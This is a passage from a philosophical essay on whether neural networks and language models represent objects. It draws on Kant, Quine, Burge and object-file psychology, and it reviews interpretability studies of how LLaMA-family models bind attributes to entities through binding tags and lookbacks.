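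The two readings would require different tests for a network. A conceptualist would require it to use concepts, and a good test of that is Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, which Leech quotes. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. To meet it, a network that represents the bus as red, and has concepts of being empty and being late, must also be able to represent the bus as empty or late. The constraint is close to the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

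A nonconceptualist would require only that the network single out the bus in space and distinguish it from its surroundings, not that it draw inferences about the bus or describe it in new ways. An image model without language might meet this requirement. If such a model failed to recombine properties freely, only a conceptualist would count this as evidence that it doesn't represent objects.

On either reading, a model trained only on text has a further difficulty. Kant says a concept with no possible intuition corresponding to it is still a thought, but one without an object. Such a model might meet every other requirement for thinking about buses but have no way of being presented with one. Models that also take images have something like sensory input, though we would still have to ask what they do with it.

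### The Apperception Engine

The computer scientist Richard Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, reads the first half of Kant's *Critique* as the design of a cognitive architecture, and he tried to turn its argument into a working program. He thinks Kant's question comes before any question about knowledge, because a system has to have beliefs about a world before we can ask whether they are justified. He also thinks that to have such beliefs, the system has to interpret its sensor readings as representing persistent objects whose properties change according to general laws, and not just predict the next reading.

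The Apperception Engine takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that would produce them (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, 2020). A theory consists of types of thing, initial facts, rules for what follows from what, and constraints on which facts can hold together.

Suppose a lamp's sensor reads on, off, on, then gives no reading, then reads on. One theory is that the lamp starts on, that whatever is on will be off at the next step, and that whatever is off will be on. The theory also includes a constraint that everything is either on or off, never both. It generates on, off, on, off, on, which matches the readings and fills the gap. The rules have to be general, so the program can't write a special rule for this lamp. But its theory can include objects that no sensor detects, if they help explain the readings.

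Many theories would fit a short sequence, so the program accepts only those that meet four unity conditions, which are Evans's version of Kant's requirement:

- Chains of relations connect all the objects with one another.
- Every property excludes some other property, as on excludes off.
- The facts at each moment jointly satisfy the theory's constraints.
- The theory's rules of change connect each moment to the next, and a fact persists until an incompatible one replaces it.

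The exclusion condition is the closest to Kant's point. Red and blue can both be present in scene A because they exclude each other only in the same object. A theory that includes this constraint therefore has to assign each colour to an object. If it assigns both to one object, it contradicts itself, and some part of it has to be revised.

Evans and colleagues tested the program on simple cellular automata (rows of cells that change state by fixed rules), rhythms and nursery tunes, sequence puzzles from intelligence tests, tasks that combined different senses, and tasks in which objects were sometimes hidden. It did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, and about as well as people on the sequence puzzles. Removing each of the unity conditions made its performance noticeably worse.

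The comparison used neural networks from 2020, so it indicates little about current ones. Each sequence contained under 300 bits, and for the letter puzzles the program was given the order of the alphabet in advance. Its input was also already divided into facts such as "sensor a is on", so much of the apprehension had been done for it. The removal tests show that the unity conditions help the program find good theories from very little data, but not that a theory must meet those conditions to be about objects.

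The program's success isn't much evidence for Evans's interpretation of Kant either. Some scholars take an intuition to be a relation between a mind and an actual material thing. Evans prefers to treat it as a representation that could exist without any such thing, partly because nobody knows how to program the other view. That is a sensible reason for an engineer, but the program therefore didn't test the rival interpretation. Evans also has to defend studying mental acts of synthesis against Strawson, who wanted to keep Kant's argument but drop those acts.

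### Fazi's account of synthesis in generative AI

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi applies the idea of synthesis to existing language models, without adding a Kantian design. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she defends the thesis of her 2024 article. She argues that a language model produces real language, rather than an imitation of it, because it combines its representations into a unified whole. She calls this whole "a representational world within" because the model has no direct access to the things its words refer to. The unity is structural, and she does not attribute a self to the model. She points out that Kant's subject is a formal condition of thinking and doesn't have to be a person.

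She is responding to Denson's commentary, *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. Denson agrees that the models produce real language through synthesis, but denies that they have a world of their own. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can recognise something as a language only if we can interpret it, and that we can interpret it only by assuming that we and its speakers mostly agree about a common world. When a chatbot invents a book, we can call that a mistake only because we take its other sentences to be about the world we live in. Denson would also replace Kant's unified subject with Sartre and Husserl's idea that experience comes together without a self to unify it.

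Fazi answers that the invented book is a mistake only for us, and that from the model's perspective its outputs are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings of representations."

This answer gives up too much of Kant. If truth for the model were only agreement with its own encodings, nothing in its world could seem one way and be another. The model would have a unified set of representations, but no counterpart to the difference between feeling a weight and judging that a body is heavy. Denson does allow for error, but by a standard that readers apply when they interpret the text. His argument supports the claim that a model's sentences can be about our world, but leaves open whether anything inside the model distinguishes how that world is from how a text describes it.

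### Whether attention is synthesis

Attention is the obvious place to look for synthesis in a transformer, because it is the step that combines vectors from different positions. For position i, an attention module computes

Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value from position j, and αᵢⱼ is its weight, which depends on how well that position's key matches the query. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for each input.

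Parts of this resemble Kant's account. The input consists of many separate vectors, and the list of words doesn't specify how to combine them. Attention also has a counterpart to reproduction, since the vectors from earlier positions remain available when the network processes later ones. The network can therefore look them up instead of having to remember them, as the woman must remember the front of the bus.

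Recognition is harder to find in attention. For Kant, a concept is a rule for what belongs together, so a combination can be wrong. A formula describes attention, but a formula also describes a planet's orbit, which doesn't follow a rule in Kant's sense. If three positions match a query equally badly, each gets a weight of one third and the module returns the average of their values, just as it would if they all matched equally well. A trained network can learn to avoid combining values by putting most of the weight on a position whose value contributes almost nothing, but this doesn't detect that a combination was mistaken, so any checking has to come from what the rest of the network does with the result.

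The unity of apperception is another obstacle. Each layer has several attention modules working in parallel, and they produce a different mixture at every position. In a standard language model, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. That makes it perhaps the nearest thing to a single point of view, but it can draw on all this information without having to make it consistent. One part of the network could represent the bus as red and another as blue, and nothing in the attention formula would prevent both from influencing the output.

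So attention by itself only resembles synthesis. A whole trained network might still meet Kant's conditions, or at least a version of them that doesn't require consciousness. Interventions on the Othello network's record of the board changed its moves, but this can't settle the question, because the moves in Othello completely determine the board and a square never looks different from how it is.

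A better test would use a story in which an object's apparent colour differs from its real colour, such as one about a red bus that looks brown under a street lamp. Altering the model's representation of the lamp should change its answers about how the bus looks but not about the bus's real colour. If the story then revealed that the "bus" was two vans parked end to end, the model should divide the windows and wheels between the vans. The researcher would also have to show, by intervening, that the model uses the same record of the bus to answer both questions about its colour, because a model could answer correctly just by having learned from other texts how people talk about colours and street lamps.

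## Telling objects apart, counting them and tracking them

Someone who mistakes two parked vans for one long bus may have every colour and shape in the right place but be wrong about how many things there are. So a person can group properties correctly and still misrepresent the objects. Some philosophers think a mind could group properties without representing any objects at all.

### Reporting properties without picking out things

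The philosopher P. F. Strawson noticed that some sentences describe the world without mentioning any particular thing, such as "it is raining here" and "there is snow there". The philosopher Han explains that these *feature-placing* sentences report that a general kind of stuff is present at some place and time. Strawson's "features" are in the world, unlike the features inside a network. "The cat is asleep" picks out a cat and describes it, but the "it" in "it is raining" picks out nothing, so we can't ask whether it is the same thing that rained yesterday.

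Clark's *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) uses this idea to explain perception. According to Cohen's *Objects, Places, and Perception* (2004), Clark argues that the senses have to assign the properties they detect to something, and that the best candidates are places around the perceiver. On this view, someone who looks at scene A perceives "red and square here, blue and circular there", which is enough to distinguish it from scene B without mentioning a square or circle as a thing. Cohen agrees that perception assigns properties to individuals but thinks the individuals are objects rather than places.

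Quilty-Dunn, in *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, goes further than Clark and argues that some binding doesn't assign properties to anything, even a place. His example is a picture of a green marble cylinder. We can describe each point in it with five coordinates: horizontal position, vertical position, hue, brightness and saturation. A picture of a marble cylinder and a wooden cube has different coordinates from one of a wooden cylinder and a marble cube. But no part of the picture works as a name for the cylinder, with other parts listing its properties.

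Quilty-Dunn thinks that human vision uses picture-like representations of this kind alongside others that do pick out objects. His main evidence is an experiment by Mordkoff and Halterman, in which participants pressed a left or right button according to which coloured shape appeared in the middle of a screen. They had no reason to attend to the other coloured shapes on either side. Some combinations of colour and shape, such as a yellow diamond, usually appeared at the sides when the left button was correct. These combinations affected responses even when neither the colour nor the shape alone predicted the correct button. The participants' visual systems had apparently registered which colour went with which shape, without the attention that Treisman thought was necessary. The researchers moved the side shapes further away and mixed in trials where attending to them would not help. This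 made it unlikely that participants were attending to the side shapes, but couldn't rule it out.

If Clark or Quilty-Dunn is right about even part of vision, a network's ability to distinguish scenes A and B is not enough to show that it represents objects.

### Two identical spheres

Grouping properties would be enough if an object were only a group of properties, as the *bundle theory* in philosophy holds. The theory seems to imply that two objects can't have exactly the same properties, because then there would be only one bundle.

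Black (1952) tests this implication in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, which is written as a dialogue. One speaker imagines a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across, with the same colour and temperature. There still seem to be two spheres, even though every property of one is also a property of the other, including its distance from a sphere just like itself.

Among other replies, the other speaker suggests that one sphere, *a*, has the property of being identical with *a*, which the other sphere lacks. His opponent answers that this only repeats that there are two spheres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* calls such a property a *thisness*. Thisnesses would preserve the principle that different things differ in some property, but they would not help a network tell duplicates apart, because nobody can detect a thisness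 by looking.

He then suggests that the spheres are in different places. But in a perfectly symmetrical universe, the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them, so being in different places can't be what makes the spheres two. He also complains that nobody could verify that there were two spheres. His opponent replies that two similar magnetic poles close together produce a characteristic field, which shows that there are two even if nobody can examine them separately. If so, we can count things without being able to tell which is which.

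Black's spheres are a problem for theories of what objects are, but less of a problem for ordinary perception. A viewer's position breaks the symmetry, because one sphere is then on the left and the other on the right. Huang and colleagues rely on this when they add location to their object code, which then lists two identical red squares as "red, square, left" and "red, square, right".

This works for a still picture, but not when things move. If a red square slides from left to right, the list first contains "red, square, left" and later "red, square, right". The same two lists would result if the square on the left vanished and a new one appeared on the right. If two identical red squares swap places, the list is the same before and after.

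A network can't track objects just by adding each one's history to its list of properties. To record that a square is "on the right, and on the left a moment ago", the network has to work out which of the earlier squares it is, and that is what the history was supposed to explain. It could do this by linking each square to the nearest one in the previous moment, but then it would be using the linking rule to track the objects.

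Vision scientists seem to need both ideas of an object. Skrzypulec finds in *Two Types of Visual Objects* (2015) that their models of how vision organises a scene describe objects as combinations of properties, while their models of how objects persist over time use an incompatible idea of an object.

### Quine on "same" and "another"

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) explains what is missing from a list of properties by asking how we could know what a word refers to. He imagines a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The word could mean *rabbit*, *undetached rabbit part* or *rabbit stage* (a brief slice of a rabbit's life). All three are present at the same times, so the linguist can't tell which one the word means by noting when people say it.

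The translations differ in what counts as one gavagai. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then a moment later to its foot, and asks whether it is the same gavagai. The answer should be yes if the word means *rabbit*, but no if it means *rabbit part* or *rabbit stage*. To ask this, though, the linguist has to know which local expression means "same". If that expression means "belongs to the same rabbit as", people will answer yes even if "gavagai" means *rabbit part*. Quine concludes that the linguist has to interpret the words for sameness, plurals and counting together, and that what people say and do never determines a single interpretation.

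Quine thinks that children face a similar task. A small child may say "mama", "red" and "water" at the right times, but each word might just report that some of the stuff is around, as in "more mama, more red, more water." Adults think of the mother as one person who keeps coming back and of red as scattered over many things, but the child need not make this distinction. Even a child who learns to say "apples" in front of a heap might take it as a word for apple stuff in heaps. Quine says we can tell that the child means individual apples only when the child copes with phrases such as "that apple", "same apple" and "another apple".

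The features found in networks look a lot like the child's first words. A feature that is active for one dog or for three doesn't, by itself, distinguish "there is a dog" from "there is some dog here". The Golden Gate Bridge feature may be like the early "mama". It is active whenever the bridge comes up, but this doesn't show that the network represents it as the same bridge each time.

Quine's standard is too demanding in two ways. His doubts about "gavagai" apply equally to English speakers, so we can't use them to argue that people refer to rabbits and networks don't. His test also requires language, and infants seem to keep track of separate objects before they can talk. In 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, and let them watch a hand add an identical doll. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and when the screen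 dropped, these infants looked longer at one doll than at two. They had apparently kept count of two things that looked alike.

The useful part of Quine's demand is his distinction between *resemblance* and *numerical identity*. Two apples can resemble each other perfectly without being the same apple, and the same apple can look different after someone bites it.

### Lopes's argument about convolutional networks

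The philosopher Jesse Lopes uses Quine's distinction and an older argument by Edmund Husserl to argue that *convolutional networks* can't represent objects. These are image models that slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Many also use *max pooling*, which replaces a group of neighbouring measurements with the largest one. If a detector for vertical edges gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 at four neighbouring points, max pooling keeps only the 0.9. The value passed to later layers indicates that there is an edge in the area, but not exactly where.

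Lopes's argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. A convolutional network forms general representations by keeping what similar inputs have in common and discarding their differences.
2. Such a representation is a blend of similar cases, so its content can only be more or less like the content of another.
3. Things are similar only in some respect, and that respect has to be the same in each of them. So similarity can't explain sameness.
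4. Concepts need a content that is exactly the same from one use to the next, and representing objects requires concepts together with the means to express identity and number.
5. So a convolutional network by itself has no concepts and represents no objects.

Step 3 comes from Husserl. A red triangle belongs to one group of similar things with a red square, and to another with a green triangle. We would naturally say that the first group shares a colour and the second a shape. Someone who wants to explain everything by similarity can't appeal to colour or shape. They have to say that the resemblances within one group resemble each other, then explain *that* resemblance by another, and so on forever.

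Lopes still sees a role for the networks in modelling the mind. He suggests that they learn approximations, such as something dog-like, which trigger a symbol for *dog* in a separate system. That system would be a *language of thought* of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended, with symbols for "same", "not" and "all".

The first step is too general. Max pooling discards the exact position of a pattern, but not every difference between similar inputs, and the pattern depends on weights the network learned in training. Many current image models are transformers, which don't need max pooling.

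Step 2 too quickly infers what a representation's content is like from its vehicle, the state that carries that content. Lopes points out that the creators of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, measured how similar it found two images by the distance between vectors of 4,096 numbers. Those distances vary continuously, but so do the voltages in a computer chip, and the chip treats every voltage in a certain range as the same symbol. A network's later layers could likewise respond in the same way to a range of vectors.

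Husserl's regress is a serious problem for the theory he was attacking, that people acquire the idea of red by *noticing* that red things are alike. A network doesn't have to notice how its inputs are alike. A coin-sorting machine drops two coins through the same hole because of their diameter, and its builder didn't have to give it a concept of diameter first. Lopes could reply that this is why the machine has no concept of diameter. That seems right, but then the machine lacks whatever turns sorting into representing, and the regress doesn't show that a network must lack this too.

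The biggest gap is in step 4, which combines two kinds of sameness. Two people may have exactly the same concept of a dog, but that doesn't help either of them tell whether the dog in the garden is the one they saw yesterday. A system could likewise have a precise concept of *dog* and be unable to keep track of individual dogs. Wynn's infants seem to have been in roughly the opposite position, since they could keep track of two dolls as separate objects, presumably without having a precise concept of a doll.

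Lopes's conclusion is still plausible for simple image classifiers, for a more ordinary reason. Suppose a detector for red squares gives 1 wherever there is one and 0 elsewhere. Max pooling turns both 1, 0, 0, 0 (one square in an area) and 1, 0, 0, 1 (two squares) into 1, so later layers that receive only that number can't tell one square from two. Lopes also mentions Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's example of a network trained to recognise the baseball player Derek Jeter. They say it treats "pictures of Derek Jeter" as a category of similar pictures and doesn't represent him as an individual. A network can recognise him in every photograph without representing that the photographs show one man. But these are limits of particular designs and training tasks, so it would take experiments to show that they apply to other networks.

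### Burge's reply

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that Quine and Strawson required too much for representing objects. Both thought that a creature has to understand something about what makes things objects, such as when two glimpses are of the same thing. Burge thinks that the creature's perceptual system has to work in the right way, but that the creature doesn't have to understand how it works or have anything like words for "same" and "another".

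He puts most weight on *perceptual constancies*, which are abilities to perceive a property as the same while its effect on the senses changes. For small angles, the angle an object takes up in view is roughly its height divided by its distance. A person 1.8 metres tall takes up about 0.18 radians at 10 metres and 0.09 radians at 20 metres. A visual system that only registered the angle would register the person shrinking to half the size as they walked away. One that also estimates the distance can multiply the two and get 1.8 metres both times, which represents something about the person rather than about its own input. It can also be wrong, because misjudging the distance will make it misjudge the height.

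Burge argues that many animals, including bees, have constancies, so representing the world objectively doesn't depend on language or on a language of thought. This is a good answer to Quine, and it gives a clear sense in which a perceptual system can be about its surroundings. But it doesn't explain how a system can be about one particular thing. A system could correctly represent properties such as height at various places without keeping track of who had them.

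Research on *ensemble perception*, the ability to perceive the average properties of a group of things, gives this worry empirical support. Quilty-Dunn describes experiments in which people judge the average size of many circles. A circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than it is, and people's averages reflect how large the circles look rather than the size of their images on the retina. So people's visual systems had adjusted the sizes before averaging them. But ensemble perception covers far more items than people can track individually, so constancy seems possible without tracking each object.

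Burge thinks that perceiving an object takes more than constancies. Barkasi and Openshaw, in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, list him among the philosophers who think it also requires tracking the object. He disagrees with Quine about whether a creature needs language to track objects. Psychologists have studied how people track them visually.

### Object files and visual indexes

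An *object file* is a temporary record that refers to one object and collects information about it. Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman introduced the idea with the example of people watching something approach through the sky and saying, "It's a bird! It's a plane! It's Superman!" "It" refers to the same thing throughout, and the visual system can replace "bird" with "plane" in the file without opening a new one. The file stays attached to the object mainly because the object follows a continuous path through space.

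Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs tested the idea in 1992 with the object-reviewing experiment. In a typical version, two empty shapes appear on a screen, and a different letter flashes inside each. The letters disappear and the shapes move to new positions. A letter then appears in one of the shapes, and participants name it as fast as they can.

Participants were faster, typically by a few tens of milliseconds, if the letter had appeared earlier in the *same* shape than if it had appeared in the other one. They had seen the letter before in both cases, so familiarity can't explain the difference. The shapes had also moved, so participants hadn't just associated the letter with a place on the screen. This is evidence against the simplest version of Clark's view. If vision assigned letters only to fixed places, the advantage shouldn't have followed the shape. Clark could say that vision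 follows a moving region, but a region that moves with one shape and keeps its contents would already serve most of the functions of an object.

Object files seem to store properties separately. Quilty-Dunn cites evidence that people can forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, or the reverse. In this respect, a file is more like a sentence, from which a word can be removed, than like a picture, where the same point has to represent both properties.

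An object file still needs some way to refer to its object, and a description won't always work. Zenon Pylyshyn encountered this problem while thinking about how people reason about geometry diagrams. Someone might first describe a line as the side of a square and later as the base of a triangle, and nothing in the two descriptions shows that they refer to the same line. Keeping a finger on the line would help, because the finger would stay there however the person described it.

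Pylyshyn proposed that vision has a few such fingers, which he called *visual indexes*. When something suddenly appears or otherwise stands out, it captures an index, which stays with it as it moves. The index doesn't encode what the thing is like, so it is more like the word "that" than a description. The visual system can then use the index to detect the thing's colour or shape. An index refers to its object through a causal link, as names do on Kripke's theory. One of Black's speakers makes a related point when he says that you can't name a spider in his garden just by thinking, because you have to catch one or describe it uniquely.

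Pylyshyn and Ron Storm developed *multiple-object tracking* in 1988 to test whether people can follow several things at once in this way. Participants saw ten identical plus signs. Up to five flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved around unpredictably for several seconds. When one sign flashed, participants had to say whether it was a target. With five targets, they were right about 87 per cent of the time.

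At the end of a trial, the signs' appearance and locations don't show which five of the ten were targets. There are 252 possible sets of five, so identifying the targets takes about 8 bits of information, none of which is in a list of the final display's properties and locations. The participants must have kept track of the targets as they moved. Barkasi and Openshaw put the usual limit at roughly four or five objects, and they mention a dispute over whether this is a limit on vision itself or on attention or working memory.

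A network's binding tag could serve as an index if it stayed with the same object while the object's properties changed. If the network instead assigned new tags at every moment, the tags would still link red with square, but they would not show which of the current squares was the earlier one.

### Seeing more objects than the brain represents

Barkasi and Openshaw use the tracking limit to argue that people can experience an object without their visual system representing it. They describe someone watching ten balls scatter at the start of a game of pool. He can track only four or five, but he seems to see all ten, and he could turn his attention to any of them.

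Their argument depends on the claim that the visual system represents an object only if it tracks that object. They defend this with a thought experiment. Suppose a red square is causing brain activity that encodes that red and square occur together. Then, at the same instant, the square turns blue and someone replaces it with another red square. The activity continues unchanged and is still accurate, because a red square is still causing it. If the activity had represented the original square as red, it would now be wrong, since that square is blue. They conclude that it represented only that red and square were together. To represent the original square, the activity would have to be *change-sensitive*, meaning that its accuracy would depend on what that square was like.

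Barkasi and Openshaw add a second case that doesn't involve the tracking limit. Someone watches a painted foam ball roll silently down a table while hearing a steel ball roll behind a curtain. Their brain combines the sight and the sound in one object file, as if there were a single ball. The file can refer to at most one ball, but they think the person sees the foam ball and hears the steel one. They suggest that experiencing an object requires only a usable flow of information about it.

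One could dispute both cases. Perhaps the person watching the pool table sees four or five balls and has a general impression of the others. The person at the table may hear only a sound and wrongly think they hear a ball. Barkasi and Openshaw answer these objections, but their answers depend partly on what we count as an experience. The thought experiment about the red squares is useful either way because it doesn't depend on consciousness. It shows that a representation can group properties correctly without yet being about any one thing.

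But it leaves a puzzle about tracking. If the swap were perfect, an object file would probably go on as before too. Barkasi and Openshaw would say that the file misrepresents the original square, because its function is to track that square. Someone else could say that the file has switched to the new square and represents it correctly. Nothing about the file at that moment settles the question, so we have to look at what the system does next. If it later detects the swap and treats the first square as having turned blue and moved elsewhere, this suggests that the file was about the first square all along.

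### Four criteria

These arguments and experiments support four criteria for saying that a system represents objects, and not merely properties:

1. **It groups properties.** It represents scene A differently from scene B. A system that assigns properties to places can do this too.
2. **It keeps duplicates apart.** It represents two identical red squares as two, as Wynn's infants seem to have done with the dolls. Location can do this in a still scene.
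3. **It keeps an object's identity through change.** It represents the square on the right as the one that was on the left, even if the square has changed colour on the way. A list of what is where at each moment doesn't do this without a rule for linking the moments.
4. **It can be wrong about one particular thing.** Its record of a square can be mistaken because that square has changed, even if another square nearby fits the record perfectly.

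A system can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others, so each needs its own test. None of them requires language or consciousness, or unlimited capacity, since people lose track of objects once there are more than a handful. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test and the closest to Kant's demand that a representation of an object be able to differ from how the object really is. A researcher would have to show the system an object, change it while a duplicate takes its place, and then reveal the swap to see whether the system corrects its record of the original or of the duplicate.

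## How language models bind attributes to entities

Grouping properties is the easiest of the four criteria to test in a language model. In a typical test, researchers tell the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. They call Alice and Bob *entities* and the countries their *attributes*.

A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and store that fact in its weights. When a prompt includes the sentence "Bob lives in Thailand", the model can't have learned that fact in training, because this Bob exists only in the prompt, and in the next prompt he might live in France. The weights are the same for both prompts, so the information that pairs Bob with Thailand has to be in the activation vectors.

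### Binding tags in LLaMA

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this task with binding tags. Their claim about attributes is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here a is an attribute such as Thailand, f(a) is a vector for that attribute, and b(k) is the tag for pair number k. The sum f(a) + b(k), written Γ(a, k), is the activation vector at the attribute's position, or at least the part of it that matters for the answer. A similar formula with its own f and b describes the entities. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

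One prediction of this account is *factorizability*, meaning that each vector carries its own piece of the information and researchers can replace it separately. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy. If we copy only the vectors at "Italy" into the position of "France" in the first text, the model should answer that Alice lives in Rome. The results in LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, fitted this prediction. When Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the entity, the model gave the new attribute for the new entity. When they asked about the old entity, it spread its probability almost evenly over the candidate answers.

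Another prediction is *position independence*. LLaMA models encode a word's position by rotating the queries and keys that attention compares, so changing the rotation can make a vector seem to come from elsewhere in the text. Feng and Steinhardt used this method to gradually shift the two entities until they had swapped positions, and the answers hardly changed. Shifting the attributes had a small effect, but it favoured whichever attribute came later, regardless of its entity, so they treated it as a general bias towards recent words.

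The most direct test was to swap the tags. The researchers couldn't observe a tag in isolation, so they estimated the difference between two tags by taking the average vector for the second attribute over 500 samples and subtracting the average vector for the first. The countries average out, which leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags without changing the countries. The table gives the model's accuracy, counting the pairing in the original text as correct.

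| Question about | No change | Attribute tags swapped | Entity tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entity | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second entity | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping them on both sides restored the right answers, which would be hard to explain if the edits had only damaged the vectors. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above, so the direction matters.

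The tags partly carry over between tasks. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tag differences in the capitals task with ones estimated from other tasks. Tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags, 0.31 for random vectors and 0.33 for guessing. So a model may use much the same tags to pair colours with shapes in a description of scene A as to pair people with countries. Swapping tags also had stronger effects in larger LLaMA and Pythia models.

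A model can also reason from the altered pairing. A harder version of the task adds the facts that the person in Paris likes tan and the person in Edinburgh likes rust, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to tan. LLaMA-65B answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. Swapping the tags on one side reduced accuracy to about a quarter, and swapping them on both sides nearly restored it.

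Unlike the symbols in a computer program, tags are locations in a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of tags in various proportions still worked as tags, provided the two in use were far enough apart. When the two were close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A text with many entities might therefore crowd the space.

### Direct binding

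Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that models can solve without tags. They gave Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, a film review to classify as positive or negative. The prompt first labeled each option with a letter, for instance C for negative and A for positive.

They then copied in vectors from a prompt where A stood for negative, but only at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it. The model switched to the other labelling almost completely. Under the tag account, nothing should have changed, because those pieces of text are identical in both prompts and "Negative" is the first option in both, so it should have the same tag. The vectors at the end of the option must already have contained its label, which the researchers call *direct binding*.

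With direct binding, the vector at one position contains both members of the pair, so no later step has to match tags. It isn't clear why the model used direct binding here. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task in this format, so the exception comes from a different model as well as a different kind of text.

### Tags that encode order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order is a large part of what distinguishes one tag from another. They had Llama 2 7B read texts that put seven things in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, followed by a question about one box. They then calculated the directions along which the vectors for the box's name in the question varied most. In the middle layers, one of these directions ordered the boxes from first mentioned to last.

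Moving Box Z's vector along this direction changed the model's answer about what the box contained. In one text, the items after the coffee were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. Steps of increasing size made the model answer stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It missed the coat and repeated the map because each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so consecutive steps can land in the same range or skip one.

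This can be consistent with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt changed where a vector seemed to be after the model had computed it. If the vector already records "second", moving it wouldn't change that. Dai and colleagues also tested whether the direction simply counts words. They put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, and the measurement along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

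Another test by Dai and colleagues weakens the case that the tags represent binding. They rewrote the texts to mention both an apple and Box E without putting the apple in the box. The order measurements for things and boxes still matched nearly as well as before. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, not the relation between the items. Two items can therefore have matching tags even when the text doesn't connect them, so something else in the model has to register that one is *in* the other. Dai and colleagues examined only vectors in the question, so how the model first assigns the order remains unknown.

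### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories about what different characters know to trace how Llama 3 70B matches its tags. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the researchers ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

In a process called a *lookback*, the model makes two copies of some identifying information. It puts one copy, the *address*, next to the information it may need later, the *payload*. It puts the other copy, the *pointer*, at the position where it will need the payload. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload. This arrangement suits a model that reads from left to right, because it processes the information before it reaches the question at the end of the text.

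The story about the drinks needs two lookbacks:

1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the order numbers of the character and the object (second character, second object) as an address. The order number of the drink (second drink) is the payload. The question about Carla and the cup supplies matching pointers, so the model retrieves "second drink".
2. "Second drink" then becomes a pointer in its own right, and the model uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

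The evidence for the intermediate stage comes from an intervention. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story with the characters and objects in the opposite order and with different drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the vector at the end of this text into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, which suggests that the vector encoded the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither text. At those layers, the vector contained something like "first drink", and the model had not yet looked up which drink that was.

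Some stories also said whether one character could see what the other did. The model seems to use another lookback to connect this sentence to the later question. The researchers changed the sentence from "cannot observe" to "can observe" by copying vectors from another story. Between layers 10 and 23, copying the sentence's vectors was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, copying the question's vectors was enough. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to copy both, as expected if pointer and address had to match.

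The model therefore keeps a record of what happened that it can use differently for different characters. This is a modest step towards separating how things are from how a character believes them to be. It is modest because a character in these stories who saw nothing usually has no belief about the drink, rather than a false one. The stories are also short and uniform, with two characters and two objects, and Prakash and colleagues analysed only cases that the model got right.

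### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

With two or three pairs, a model can get by with knowing that it needs the second drink. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether this is still enough with twenty. They found that models combine order with two other ways of retrieving an answer. To tell the three apart, they built pairs of texts in which each would lead to a different answer:

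| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other text | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the other text and stopped at the last layer before it looks up the answer. They then copied the vector at the end of that text into the same place in the original run. What the model says next depends on what the copied vector contains:

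- *Positional* retrieval looks for the answer by its place in the list. Ann comes second in the other text, so the model should take the second item of the original and answer "jam".
- *Lexical* retrieval uses the word in the question. The word is "Ann", and in the original text Ann loves ale, so the model should answer "ale".
- *Reflexive* retrieval uses a pointer to the answer word itself. The answer in the other text is pie, which also occurs in the original, so the model should answer "pie".

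If the copied vector had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

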